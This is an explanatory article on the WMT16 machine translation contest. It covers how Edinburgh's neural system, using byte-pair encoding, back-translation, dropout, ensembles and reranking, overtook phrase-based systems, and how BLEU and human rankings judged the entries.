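# WMT16: the year neural machine translation overtook phrase-based systems

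## Machine translation and its annual contest before 2016

WMT16 was the 2016 edition of WMT, an annual contest and research meeting on machine translation, the translation of text from one human language into another by computer. It took place in Berlin on 11 and 12 August 2016. Statistical systems that assemble a translation from short stretches of already translated text had long led the field. In 2016 neural networks from the University of Edinburgh ranked first, or tied for first, in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. (A translation direction is one source language into one target language, so English to German and German to English count as two.)

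### The contest

The series began in New York in June 2006 as a two-day workshop. Its announcement, WMT's *NAACL 2006 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (2006), noted that statistical systems from research labs already beat commercial ones for language pairs such as Chinese–English. Philipp Koehn, then at Edinburgh, and Christof Monz, then at Queen Mary, University of London, ran the shared task, in which every team translates the same text. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, counted 14 teams from 11 institutions. Most used phrase-based systems trained on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. The organisers had no money for judges, so participants and volunteers spent about 180 hours judging the output. Participants still judged the output ten years later, when WMT (2016) expected each team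 to rank 300 sets of five translations for every language pair it entered.

After ten workshops, the meeting became a conference in 2016. Researchers from universities and company laboratories, including Charles University in Prague, Edinburgh, Johns Hopkins and Microsoft Research, organised it with funding from the European Union. The contest still runs, and the conference met in Budapest in October 2026 (WMT, 2026). *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry by a team that included Monz, which used large language models in all 23 translation directions.

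For the 2016 news translation task, the organisers released two kinds of training data in January. Parallel data are sentences paired with their translations, and there were about 4.6 million pairs for German and English. Monolingual data are text in one language, which is far easier to find, and the German news text alone ran to 187 million sentences. The organisers released the test set on 18 April, and teams had until 24 April to submit their translations. For most language pairs, the test set held about 3,000 sentences from news articles, half from English-language outlets and half from outlets in the other language. Professional translators produced the human translations.

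The WMT (2016) rules divided entries by their training data. Constrained systems used only the data that the organisers supplied, though their builders could add basic linguistic tools such as parsers. Teams that used other data had to say so. The organisers wanted mainly constrained entries, because comparing them shows differences in method rather than in how much text each team owns. They also collected translations from four online services. The companies had not submitted these themselves, so the results list them as ONLINE-A, B, F and G. Nobody outside the companies knew how the services worked, so the organisers treated them as unconstrained.

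The WMT16 news task received 102 submissions from 24 institutions, plus 36 online entries, according to *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016). It covered 12 translation directions, to and from English for Czech, Finnish, German, Romanian, Russian and Turkish. Nine smaller tasks covered IT translation, biomedical translation, pronouns, image descriptions, document alignment, post-editing, system tuning, and two ways of estimating translation quality.

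### Phrase-based translation

*Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) describes how to build a translator from phrases, where a phrase is any run of consecutive words.

The first step is to extract phrase pairs from the parallel data. A program links each word to its counterpart in the translation, then collects every pair of phrases whose words link only to each other. From 320,000 German–English sentence pairs, Koehn and colleagues obtained about two million distinct phrase pairs of up to three words, and longer phrases helped little. The phrases need not be grammatical units. Neither German "es gibt" (literally "it gives") nor its translation "there is" is one. When Koehn and colleagues kept only grammatical units, they lost more than 80% of the pairs and the translations got worse.

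Next the system needs a way to score candidate translations. Sennrich (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation*, a set of slides by one of the builders of Edinburgh's neural system, gives the general formula:

t* = argmaxₜ Σₘ λₘ hₘ(s, t)

Here s is the source sentence and t is a candidate translation. Each feature hₘ is a number that measures one aspect of how well t translates s, and λₘ is its weight. The sum runs over all M features, and t* is the candidate with the highest total. One feature is the probability of the phrase pairs, which is estimated by counting. For example, the probability of "es gibt" given "there is" is the share of extracted pairs with "there is" on the English side that have "es gibt" on the German side. Another feature is the language model, which uses monolingual text to estimate how likely a string of words is in the target language. Others cover reordering and length.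 Developers tune the weights on a separate set of sentences, usually to get the best automatic score.

In this example with invented numbers, a phrase-based system scores two candidate translations of "es gibt ein Haus" on two features, the phrase pairs and the language model. Both features are base-10 logarithms of probabilities, with a weight of 1 for the phrase pairs and 0.5 for the language model.

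| | "there is a house" | "it gives a house" |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase pairs | es gibt / there is (0.5), ein Haus / a house (0.8) | es / it (0.6), gibt / gives (0.5), ein Haus / a house (0.8) |
| Log of their product | −0.40 | −0.62 |
| Log of language model probability | −4 | −6 |
| Weighted total | −0.40 − 2 = −2.40 | −0.62 − 3 = −3.62 |

The first candidate wins, mostly on the language model.

A real sentence has far too many candidate translations to list, so the last step is a search. The program starts from an empty translation and builds it from left to right. It repeatedly picks source words it has not yet covered, appends an English phrase for them, and updates the score. It might append "there is" for "es gibt", then "a house" for "ein Haus". It keeps only the most promising partial translations, judged by their score so far and an estimate of the score for the remaining words. Koehn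 and colleagues found that keeping 100 at each stage was enough. The search can miss the best candidate, so in practice the formula holds only approximately.

Syntax-based systems also learn from translated text, but their translation rules use grammatical structure, so a rule can move a whole noun phrase or clause. Rule-based systems, such as those from the companies Systran and PROMT, rely instead on dictionaries and grammar rules written by people.

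By Sennrich's account the main line of research on statistical systems was feature engineering: finding one more useful hₘ to put into the sum.

### BLEU, the automatic score

Research of that kind needs a cheap way to tell whether a change helped. The usual one is BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"), which compares a system's output with a human reference translation. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. Then

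BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

Suppose the reference is "there is a house near the river" and the output is "there is a house by the river". Six of the seven words match, as do four of the six word pairs, two of the five triples and one of the four sequences of four. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1 and the score is about 49. A harmless synonym has lowered the score from 100 by as much as the wrong word would have in "there is a house under the river". In practice, the counts are taken over the whole test set.

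Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) described three faults in BLEU in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. BLEU cannot recognise a synonym that is missing from the reference. It penalises the loss of a name no more than the loss of "the". It accounts for word order only within short matching sequences, and they calculated that one 18-token output could be reordered in at least 40,320 ways with a similar score.

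Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran's rule-based system with a phrase-based system that they had trained on only one sixty-fourth of the training data, to bring its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated translations of 300 sentences and found Systran's far better than its score implied. The researchers concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking one system as it improves or for comparing similar systems, but not for comparing radically different ones. The same thing happened at WMT16, where PROMT's rule-based English-to-German system scored 23.4 BLEU but tied in the human rankings with systems that scored between 29 and 31. Neural and phrase-based systems are different enough for this warning to apply, which is a good reason to give human rankings more weight than BLEU when comparing them.

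### Neural translation up to 2015

Neural machine translation replaces the phrase table, the separate language model and the hand-picked features with a single network. Developers train all parts of the network together on parallel data to give a high probability to the correct translation.

The early designs had two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence one word at a time and after each word updates a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that summarises the sentence so far. The decoder takes the final vector and produces the translation word by word. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the vector and the words it has already produced. Researchers first used such networks as an add-on to phrase-based systems. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation (2014)*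 added an encoder-decoder's score for each phrase pair as one more feature, which raised BLEU for English to French. Adding a neural language model as well gave the best result, 34.6 against 33.3 for the phrase-based system alone.

The encoder-decoder did much worse on its own. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) reported a score of 13.9 BLEU for it, against 33.3 for Moses, the standard phrase-based software, again from English to French. The network handled short sentences of common words reasonably well but translated long ones very badly. It turned one long test sentence, about reconciling access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools, into a French sentence about the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company.

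Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation was that the vector had too little room for a long sentence. It has the same length whether the sentence has five words or fifty, so some of a long sentence's information has to be left out. They could not rule out a fault in the decoder, because two quite different encoders had failed in the same way.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the single vector. Their encoder keeps one vector hⱼ for every source word j (no relation to the features hₘ above). It processes the sentence both forwards and backwards, so hⱼ carries information about the whole sentence but mostly about the words around j. Before producing target word i, the network scores each source word for relevance:

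eᵢⱼ = a(dᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

where dᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's state at that moment and a is a small network trained along with the rest. It then turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The context vector, which the decoder uses for this one word, is the weighted sum

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

In attention, the weights on the source words change with every target word, so the decoder can draw on different parts of the source. To translate "the man" into French as "l'homme", the network has to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" based on the noun. In Bahdanau and colleagues' example, the weights for "l'" fall on both "the" and "man".

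They trained networks with and without attention on the same data and compared both with Moses:

| BLEU, English to French | All test sentences | Sentences with no unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder without attention | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| With attention | 26.8 | 34.2 |
| With attention, longer training | 28.5 | 36.2 |
| Moses (phrase-based) | 33.3 | 35.6 |

The network with attention showed no loss of quality even on sentences of 50 words or more. The two networks differed mainly in whether the whole sentence had to pass through one vector, so this is fairly strong evidence that a single vector lacked room for long sentences.

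In the table, the network matched or slightly beat Moses on sentences where it knew every word, but over all sentences it was about five points behind. Its vocabulary held the 30,000 most frequent words of each language, and every other word became the same "unknown" symbol. This limit is a serious problem for German, which forms compounds freely. The German side of one web corpus supplied for WMT16 contains 1.6 million distinct word forms. Sennrich's slides give the example "The indoor temperature is very pleasant", which a network of this kind renders as "Die UNK ist sehr angenehm", with the unknown symbol in place of "indoor temperature". A later system with a much larger vocabulary mistranslated it as "Innenpool" (indoor pool). Sennrich remarks that a closed vocabulary gets a system 95% of the way if one cares only about automatic metrics, but the rare words it loses tend to be the informative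 ones. Edinburgh addressed the problem with byte-pair encoding, which splits words into frequent pieces.

The other weakness was in using monolingual data. In the comparison above, Moses had 418 million extra words of it that the neural networks did not. A phrase-based system can use such text easily because its language model is just one feature in the sum. Researchers tried the same with neural systems in 2015, adding a separate language model's score to the network's, but by Sennrich's account it barely helped. They also couldn't simply train the network on the extra text, because each prediction depends on a context vector computed from a source sentence, which monolingual text lacks. So although a neural system from Montreal was already competitive at the 2015 contest, neural translation still had no good use for those 187 million sentences of German news. Edinburgh got around this with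 back-translation, in which a machine writes the missing source sentences.

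## What Edinburgh's neural system added, part by part

Edinburgh's neural entry was an encoder-decoder with attention plus a few additions. In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) started with a plain encoder-decoder with attention, added one part at a time and measured BLEU after each step. Little else changed between steps, so each step is a controlled test of the part added.

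The plain network represented each word or word piece as 500 numbers and had hidden layers of 1,024 units. It trained on batches of 80 sentences, none longer than 50 words or pieces. To translate, it kept the 12 most probable partial translations at each step, a method called beam search. The English-to-Czech version took three weeks to train on 52 million sentence pairs. In the 2026 retrospective *10 years of Byte-Pair Encoding Tokenization*, Sennrich recalls that the group had four graphics cards when it took up neural translation in 2015.

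### Byte-pair encoding

Sennrich chose the first problem to work on by reading translations. Montreal had just entered a neural system in the 2015 contest, and its German was often more grammatical than that of Edinburgh's systems. When translating "We are expecting there to be a significant amount of cancellations", it correctly put the verb at the end of the German clause, while Edinburgh's phrase-based system left the verb out. But the neural system handled compounds badly, translating "reception centre for refugees" as "Rezeption", which means "front desk".

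In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) looked at 100 rare words from the German training text and found that 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A human translator can usually handle such words without having seen them, by translating the parts or copying the letters. A network can do the same if its vocabulary consists of parts of words.

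To choose the parts, they adapted byte-pair encoding, a data compression algorithm from 1994. The program writes every word in the training text as a string of characters plus an end-of-word marker (· below). It counts all neighbouring pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. For example, a made-up text might contain only the words "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3).

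| Merge | Pair (count) | low | lower | newest | widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w e s t · | w i d e s t · |
| 1 | e + s (9) | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w es t · | w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t (9) | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w est · | w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · (9) | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o (7) | lo w · | lo w e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
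| 5 | lo + w (7) | low · | low e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |

When pairs tie, this program merges the one it finds first. If the word "lowest" appears in a test sentence, the program splits it into characters and applies the five merges in the same order, which gives "low" and "est·". Both pieces occur in the training data, though the whole word does not. Three more merges would make "newest" a single symbol. In general, frequent words end up whole while rare ones stay in pieces.

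The number of merges is the only setting. With no merges, the German training text has about 3,000 distinct symbols but is 550 million symbols long. Left as whole words, it is 100 million words long but has 1.75 million distinct words, far too many for the network. Edinburgh used 89,500 merges, which left 82,000 distinct symbols and made the text only 11% longer than it was as whole words.

The Edinburgh team learned the merges on both languages together. If each language has its own merges, the same name can split differently on the two sides, which makes it harder for the network to match the pieces. In an English-to-Russian test with separate merges, "rakfisk", a Norwegian fish dish, came out as "prafisk". Russian needed an extra step because its alphabet shares no symbols with English. The team converted the Russian text to Latin letters under the ISO 9 standard, learned the merges on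 the combined text, and converted the merges back to Cyrillic.

The 2016 baseline already contained BPE, so the 2016 tests didn't measure its effect. The closest available measurements are from the 2015 experiments. In English to German, a network that wrote an "unknown" symbol for rare words scored 20.6 BLEU, one that looked them up in a dictionary scored 22.0, and one with BPE scored 22.8. In English to Russian, where copying a name rarely works, the scores were 18.8, 19.1 and 20.4. These gains are modest because the 50,000 most frequent German words make up 93% of the text. For words beyond the 500,000th in frequency, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 35%.

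BLEU also misses much of the benefit. In the earlier "indoor temperature" example, the word-level networks produced an unknown symbol or "Innenpool". In Sennrich's slides, the BPE network correctly joins "Innen" and "temperatur" into "Innentemperatur", but the human reference has "Raumklima" (room climate). All three outputs match the reference in the same words, so they get the same BLEU score.

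Splitting words into subwords can also cause translation errors. In *Edinburgh's Statistical Machine Translation Systems for WMT16*, Williams, Sennrich and colleagues (2016) applied BPE to the Finnish side of a phrase-based system and gained 1.2 BLEU, but the system translated the footballer Balotelli's name as "Baloo, Hotel".

The BPE paper won a Test-of-Time award from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2026), and Sennrich says the vast majority of large language models still use its method to split text.

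### Back-translation

Back-translation supplies the source sentences that monolingual text lacks. To improve a German-to-English system, Edinburgh translated 4.2 million English news sentences into German with an English-to-German system. The team paired each machine-translated German sentence with its English original, mixed these pairs with the human translations, and trained on both without marking which was which.

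The errors are all in the German input, so the network still learns to produce English that people wrote. Using machine output as the target would teach it to imitate machine translation.

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, compared back-translation with a simpler method that pairs every monolingual sentence with the same one-word dummy source. From English to German, the dummy method raised BLEU on the 2015 test set from 22.8 to 23.2, while back-translation raised it to 25.7. With too many dummy examples, the network stops relying on the source sentence. Another week of training did not improve the baseline's score, which suggests that longer training alone does not explain the gains.

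The quality of the back-translations mattered little. Producing them with a system that scored 6 BLEU higher improved the final system by only 0.6 or 0.7 BLEU.

Sennrich and colleagues found evidence for three reasons why the method works:

- **Subject matter.** The added text was news, like the test set. The same system gained 2.9 BLEU on news but only 1.2 on TED talks.
- **Less overfitting.** A network overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new sentences. In Turkish to English, with only 320,000 sentence pairs, the researchers back-translated the English half of the existing pairs, which added no new English at all. BLEU still rose by 1.7 on average. New English text raised it by 2.7.
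- **More natural output.** The network sometimes builds German words that are absent from the parallel data. A native speaker's judgments, combined with a search of the monolingual text, put the share of natural words among these at 75% without back-translation and 83% with it.

For WMT16, Edinburgh back-translated between 2 and 10 million sentences per direction. One graphics card could translate about 200,000 sentences a day, so 10 million would have occupied it for 50 days. Whether so many were necessary is a practical question, and the Czech-to-English tests bear on it:

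| Back-translated sentences | None | 2.5 million | 5 million | 7.5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, Czech to English | 25.3 | 29.4 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 30.1 |

The first 2.5 million sentences brought 4.1 of the 4.8 points, but back-translation may not account for all of that gain. In the same step, Sennrich and colleagues added five copies of a small news commentary corpus and cut the older parallel data down to a sample, which also moved the training mix closer to news. The later steps better isolate the effect of the amount of synthetic text, and their gains are small.

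### Dropout, ensembles and reranking

Romanian had only 600,000 sentence pairs, and the baseline overfitted badly. To counter this, Edinburgh used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. The network then can't rely on any one unit, which makes it harder to memorise the training data.

Dropout randomly switches off units in a network during training. If the selection changes at every word, a network that reads word by word loses information it needs to carry across the sentence. Edinburgh used the method from Yarin Gal's *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), which keeps the same units switched off throughout the sentence. The team dropped units with a probability of 0.2 and also deleted whole words with a probability of 0.1. BLEU rose from 22.7 to 27.8 for Romanian to English, and from 19.2 to 23.9 in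 the other direction. In an English-to-German test with 8 million sentence pairs, dropout brought no improvement after ten days of training, which is consistent with the idea that dropout mainly helps when data are scarce.

An ensemble is a group of networks that translate together by combining their probabilities for each next word, which tends to cancel errors that only one network makes. Edinburgh lacked the resources to train several networks per direction, so the team saved copies of one network as it trained and combined the last four. For Czech to English, they combined eight copies from two training runs that continued from the same baseline. Ensembling added between 0.1 and 1.7 BLEU.

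Copies saved from a single training run resemble each other, so these figures probably understate what an ensemble can do. Sennrich, Birch and colleagues (2017), in *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17*, tested ensembles of such copies and ensembles of separately trained networks. On the 2016 German-to-English test set, four copies from one run scored 0.1 BLEU higher than the single network, and separately trained networks scored 1.1 higher.

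Sennrich and colleagues added reranking because they noticed that the decoder sometimes relied only on the words it had already produced and ignored the source sentence. They trained a second set of networks on reversed target sentences, so that these produced the last word first. The main ensemble generated its 50 best translations, the right-to-left ensemble also scored each one, and the system chose the translation with the best average score.

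In an invented example, the main ensemble gives translation A a log probability of −4.0 and translation B −4.4, while the right-to-left ensemble gives them −7.0 and −5.0. A scores higher in the main ensemble, but B has the higher average (−4.7 against −5.5), so the system outputs B. With the second ensemble, a word has to be likely given the words after it as well as the words before it.

In *Agreement on Target-bidirectional Neural Machine Translation* (2016), Liu, Utiyama and colleagues independently developed the same idea and measured the fault directly. In Japanese-to-English translations by a left-to-right network, the first five words scored 29.4 on a version of BLEU for partial sentences, and the last five scored 25.4. Adding a right-to-left network raised the scores to 29.5 and 28.6.

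Edinburgh's reranking with a right-to-left network added 1.0 or 1.1 BLEU on the 2016 test set in the three language directions where they submitted it. All the copies in the main ensemble came from one training run and the right-to-left network came from another, so Edinburgh's tests can't show whether any second network would have helped as much by making the ensemble more varied. Liu and colleagues found that five networks in each direction scored 35.0, while ten right-to-left networks scored 34.2. This suggests that mixing directions helps, though the benefit may shrink as networks improve. In 2017 Sennrich and colleagues gained between 0 and 1 BLEU from reranking, and attributed the smaller gain to stronger single networks.

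### The gains together

In the table, each score includes the parts in the columns to its left. All scores are for the 2016 test set.

| BLEU | Baseline | Dropout | Back-translation | Ensemble | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 28.5 | – | 36.2 | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| English to German | 26.8 | – | 31.6 | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| Czech to English | 25.3 | – | 30.1 | 31.4 | – |
| English to Czech | 20.9 | – | 23.7 | 24.8 | 25.8 |
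| Romanian to English | 22.7 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 33.9 | – |
| English to Romanian | 19.2 | 23.9 | 28.1 | 28.2 | – |
| Russian to English | 22.5 | – | 26.9 | 28.0 | – |
| English to Russian | 20.3 | – | 24.3 | 26.0 | – |

For Romanian to English, the score rose 5.5 points between the dropout and back-translation steps, but 1.4 of those points came from removing accents from the Romanian text, where they were used inconsistently. Back-translation gave the largest gain in every direction except the two involving Romanian, where dropout gave a slightly larger one.

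Sennrich and colleagues added the parts in only one order, which affects how much each part appears to contribute. Dropout and back-translation both reduce overfitting, so dropout would probably have added less for Romanian if back-translation had come first. Chance also affects the scores. In their 2015 work on BPE, Sennrich and colleagues saw differences of up to 1 BLEU between models on their development set. The gains from back-translation, from 2.8 to 7.7 points, far exceed that, but some of the gains from ensembles and reranking do not.

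### The neural baseline against Edinburgh's phrase-based system

Edinburgh also entered phrase-based systems in 2016. From German to English, its phrase-based system scored 35.1, 6.6 points above the neural baseline's 28.5. Back-translation raised the neural score to 36.2, and the ensemble and reranking widened the neural system's lead to 3.5 points. From English to German, the phrase-based system scored 28.4, while the neural system scored 26.8 before back-translation and 31.6 after it. So attention and BPE were not enough by themselves to overtake a good phrase-based system.

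The neural baseline was at a disadvantage, though, because it used no monolingual data, while the phrase-based system had three language models trained on large amounts of English text. Back-translation removed much of that disadvantage, and it helped phrase-based translation far less. When Sennrich and colleagues gave both kinds of system the same back-translated text in 2015, the phrase-based system gained 0.7 BLEU and the neural system gained 2.9. The phrase-based system therefore could not have kept its lead just by adopting the same method.

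The gain from back-translation varied considerably with the test set. On the 2015 set, it raised the neural system's German-to-English score by only 3.5 points, from 26.4 to 29.9, the same score as the 2016 phrase-based system. Adding the ensemble and reranking raised the neural system's score to 32.1, which put it ahead.

BLEU can also misstate how much back-translation helps, depending on the language in which the test sentences were first written. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019) splits its test sentences by original language. From German to English, back-translation raised BLEU from 43.0 to 48.7 on sentences first written in English, but lowered it from 40.3 to 38.6 on sentences first written in German. Professional translators nevertheless preferred the output with back-translation in both groups, apparently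 because it was more fluent. The networks in that study were larger and later than Edinburgh's, but about half of the WMT16 test set also came from English-language outlets, so the jump from 28.5 to 36.2 may come largely from that half. Back-translation probably did help Edinburgh's system, but the BLEU gain is a poor measure of how much.

From Romanian to English, the neural system scored 33.9 BLEU even with every part added, below the 35.2 that Williams and colleagues reached with a phrase-based system.

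## How human judges ranked the systems

For Romanian to English, human judges ranked Edinburgh's neural system above its phrase-based one, although the neural system had scored 1.3 BLEU points lower. WMT16's official results are based on the judges' rankings.

### The ranking method

Researchers from 33 groups did the judging, using 150 accounts. A judge saw a source sentence, a human translation of it and up to five unlabeled machine translations in random order. The judge then ranked the machine translations from best to worst, with ties allowed. Bojar and colleagues collected 32,499 of these rankings, which took 939 hours.

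The judges' rankings yielded 569,287 pairwise comparisons between systems. Each ranking of five translations contained ten comparisons, which would have made 324,990 in total, but the number was higher because different systems often produced the same translation. Judges saw such a translation only once, and the organisers credited the result to every system that had produced it.

To measure how far the judges agreed, Bojar and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

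κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is how often two judges gave the same verdict on a pair (better, worse or tied), and P(E) is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.357 over the 12 directions, which is only "fair" by a common rule of thumb. If judges call 20% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly, P(E) is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.36, and a kappa of 0.357 means that two judges agree on about 59% of pairs. When the same judge saw a pair twice, kappa was 0.529, or agreement on about 70% of pairs under the same assumption.

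A single judge's comparison is weak evidence, but each system took part in about 4,100 comparisons on average, so much of the noise cancels out. The results are less certain for English to Romanian, with 946 comparisons per system, than for Czech to English, with 10,482.

The organisers turned the comparisons into scores with a version of TrueSkill, a method that Microsoft researchers created to rate players of online games. It keeps an estimate μ of each system's skill and a measure σ of how uncertain that estimate is. Leaving ties aside, when system A beats system B, A's estimate rises by

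(σ_A² / c) × φ(t) / Φ(t), where t = (μ_A − μ_B) / c

Here c combines the uncertainty about both systems with the randomness of a single verdict. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ is the area to the left of t, which equals the probability that A would win. The factor φ/Φ is only 0.06 if A was the clear favourite (t = 2), 0.80 if the two looked equal (t = 0), and 2.37 if A was the clear underdog (t = −2). So beating a strong system counts for much more than beating a weak one.

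Some differences in score could be due to chance. To find out which, the organisers drew 1,000 new sets of comparisons at random from the original set, so that some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. They ran TrueSkill on each set, which gave every system 1,000 ranks. Discarding the 25 highest and 25 lowest left a range of plausible ranks for each system. Systems with overlapping ranges form a cluster and officially count as tied.

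### The official results

| Translation direction | First place | Edinburgh's neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | Edinburgh neural | First |
| English to Czech | Edinburgh neural | First |
| German to English | Edinburgh neural | First |
| English to German | Edinburgh neural | First |
| Romanian to English | ONLINE-B, Edinburgh neural | Tied for first |
| English to Romanian | Edinburgh neural, QT21 combination | Tied for first |
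| Russian to English | AMU-UEDIN, ONLINE-G, National Research Council Canada, ONLINE-B, Edinburgh neural | Tied for first |
| English to Russian | PROMT rule-based | Tied for second |
| Finnish to English | Edinburgh phrase-based, ONLINE-G, ONLINE-B, Helsinki | Not entered |
| English to Finnish | ONLINE-G, Abu-MaTran neural, ONLINE-B, Abu-MaTran combination, Helsinki | Not entered |
| Turkish to English | ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G, ONLINE-A | Not entered |
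| English to Turkish | ONLINE-G, ONLINE-B | Not entered |

Edinburgh's neural system won most clearly from German to English, with a TrueSkill score of 0.82 against the runner-up's 0.25. The margins were smaller from English into Czech and German, where the runners-up were also neural. New York University and Montreal came second for Czech (0.43 against 0.59), and the company MetaMind came second for German (0.40 against 0.49). Edinburgh's own phrase-based system came 13th or 14th of 15 from English to German. In these two directions at least, the advantage of neural translation did not depend on one team's work.

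The tie for first from Russian to English overstates how well Edinburgh's neural system did. Its rank range was 4–5, while AMU-UEDIN, a hybrid of neural and phrase-based translation, had a range of 1–2. Those ranges do not overlap, and the two systems share a cluster only because the three systems between them had overlapping ranges of 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5.

Sennrich and colleagues list this result as fifth place and Romanian to English as second, so they count only five first places. They also report that their system was the best constrained one, or tied for best, in seven directions. WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), the organisers' slides, also gives Edinburgh seven first places, four outright and three tied, but includes Russian to English instead of English to Russian.

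### Where BLEU misled

The English-to-German results show how far BLEU can depart from human judgment. Sennrich gives both measures:

| English to German | BLEU | Official rank |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh neural | 34.2 | 1 |
| Edinburgh syntax-based | 30.6 | 3 |
| New York and Montreal neural | 30.8 | 4 |
| ONLINE-A | 29.9 | 5–10 |
| PROMT rule-based | 23.4 | 5–10 |
| Edinburgh phrase-based | 28.4 | 13–14 |
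| ONLINE-G | 23.8 | 14–15 |

ONLINE-G had almost the same BLEU score as PROMT, but judges placed it at the bottom. PROMT also ranked above Edinburgh's phrase-based system, which scored five BLEU points higher. This is likely because statistical systems learn the wording that translators use most often, while a correct rule-based translation may share few word sequences with the reference. Bojar and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same effect for syntax-based systems.

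BLEU could also overrate a system. *The JHU Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2016* (Ding, Duh and colleagues, 2016) reports that JHU's English-to-Turkish system had the highest BLEU score, 9.8. Human judges placed it fifth or sixth of nine.

### Fluency and adequacy

A ranking shows which translation judges preferred but not why. In a separate trial, the organisers asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate one machine translation at a time from 0 to 100. For adequacy, workers rated how well the machine translation expressed the meaning of a human translation. For fluency, they saw no human translation and rated only how good the English was. The organisers also included translations they had deliberately damaged by replacing some of the words with a random phrase. They discarded all the ratings of any worker who did not reliably score these lower, which removed more than half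 of the ratings.

The adequacy ratings agreed closely with the official scores, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.997 in the seven directions the trial covered. This makes it less likely that the official judges, who mostly came from competing teams, distorted the results.

The crowd ratings also help with a second concern, that the official ranking may have favored neural systems by leaving out sentences of more than 30 words. Long sentences had been a weakness of neural translation, and the crowd ratings had no such limit. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) later found that phrase-based translation did better only on sentences of 60 or more word pieces, so the limit probably mattered little.

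The next table compares Edinburgh's neural system with ONLINE-B, a strong statistical system that took part in all the same directions.

| Into English from | Fluency, Edinburgh | Fluency, ONLINE-B | Adequacy, Edinburgh | Adequacy, ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 78.7 | 64.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 |
| German | 77.5 | 68.4 | 75.8 | 72.2 |
| Russian | 74.3 | 67.8 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| Romanian | 71.9 | 66.7 | 71.2 | 73.9 |
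| Average | 75.6 | 66.9 | 73.4 | 72.4 |

Edinburgh's average lead was about 13% in fluency (8.7 points) but only 1% in adequacy (1 point). In adequacy, it was ahead for Czech and German and behind for Russian and Romanian. Edinburgh's lead in both measures shrinks at every step from the language with the most parallel data to the one with the least: Czech (52 million sentence pairs), German (4.2 million), Russian (2.1 million) and Romanian (0.6 million). This fits the idea that neural systems need more data to get the meaning right, but four languages are few, and ONLINE-B's training data are unknown.

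Sennrich gives an example of a fluent translation with the wrong meaning. The German word "Schläger" can mean an attacker, a racket or a bat, and Edinburgh's network produced "There he was attacked again by the racket and another male person." A later test with about 7,400 examples measured how often the 2016 German-to-English network gave a correct human translation a higher probability than copies that used the wrong sense of one noun. The network succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with roughly 96% for people.

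Such errors are easy to miss because nothing in the English looks wrong. When Koehn and Knowles tested systems on subjects absent from their training data, phrase-based systems often left German words untranslated, which a reader would at least notice. But a neural system trained on software texts translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused".

### Russian and the hybrid system

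From English to Russian, PROMT's rule-based system won by a wide margin, with a score of 0.79 against 0.30 for the runner-up. Crowd workers also rated it highest for adequacy, at 69.0, while Edinburgh's neural system got 63.2. Hand-written grammar rules may have produced Russian's many word endings more reliably, but the contest did not test that explanation. From Russian to English, PROMT came eighth or ninth of ten.

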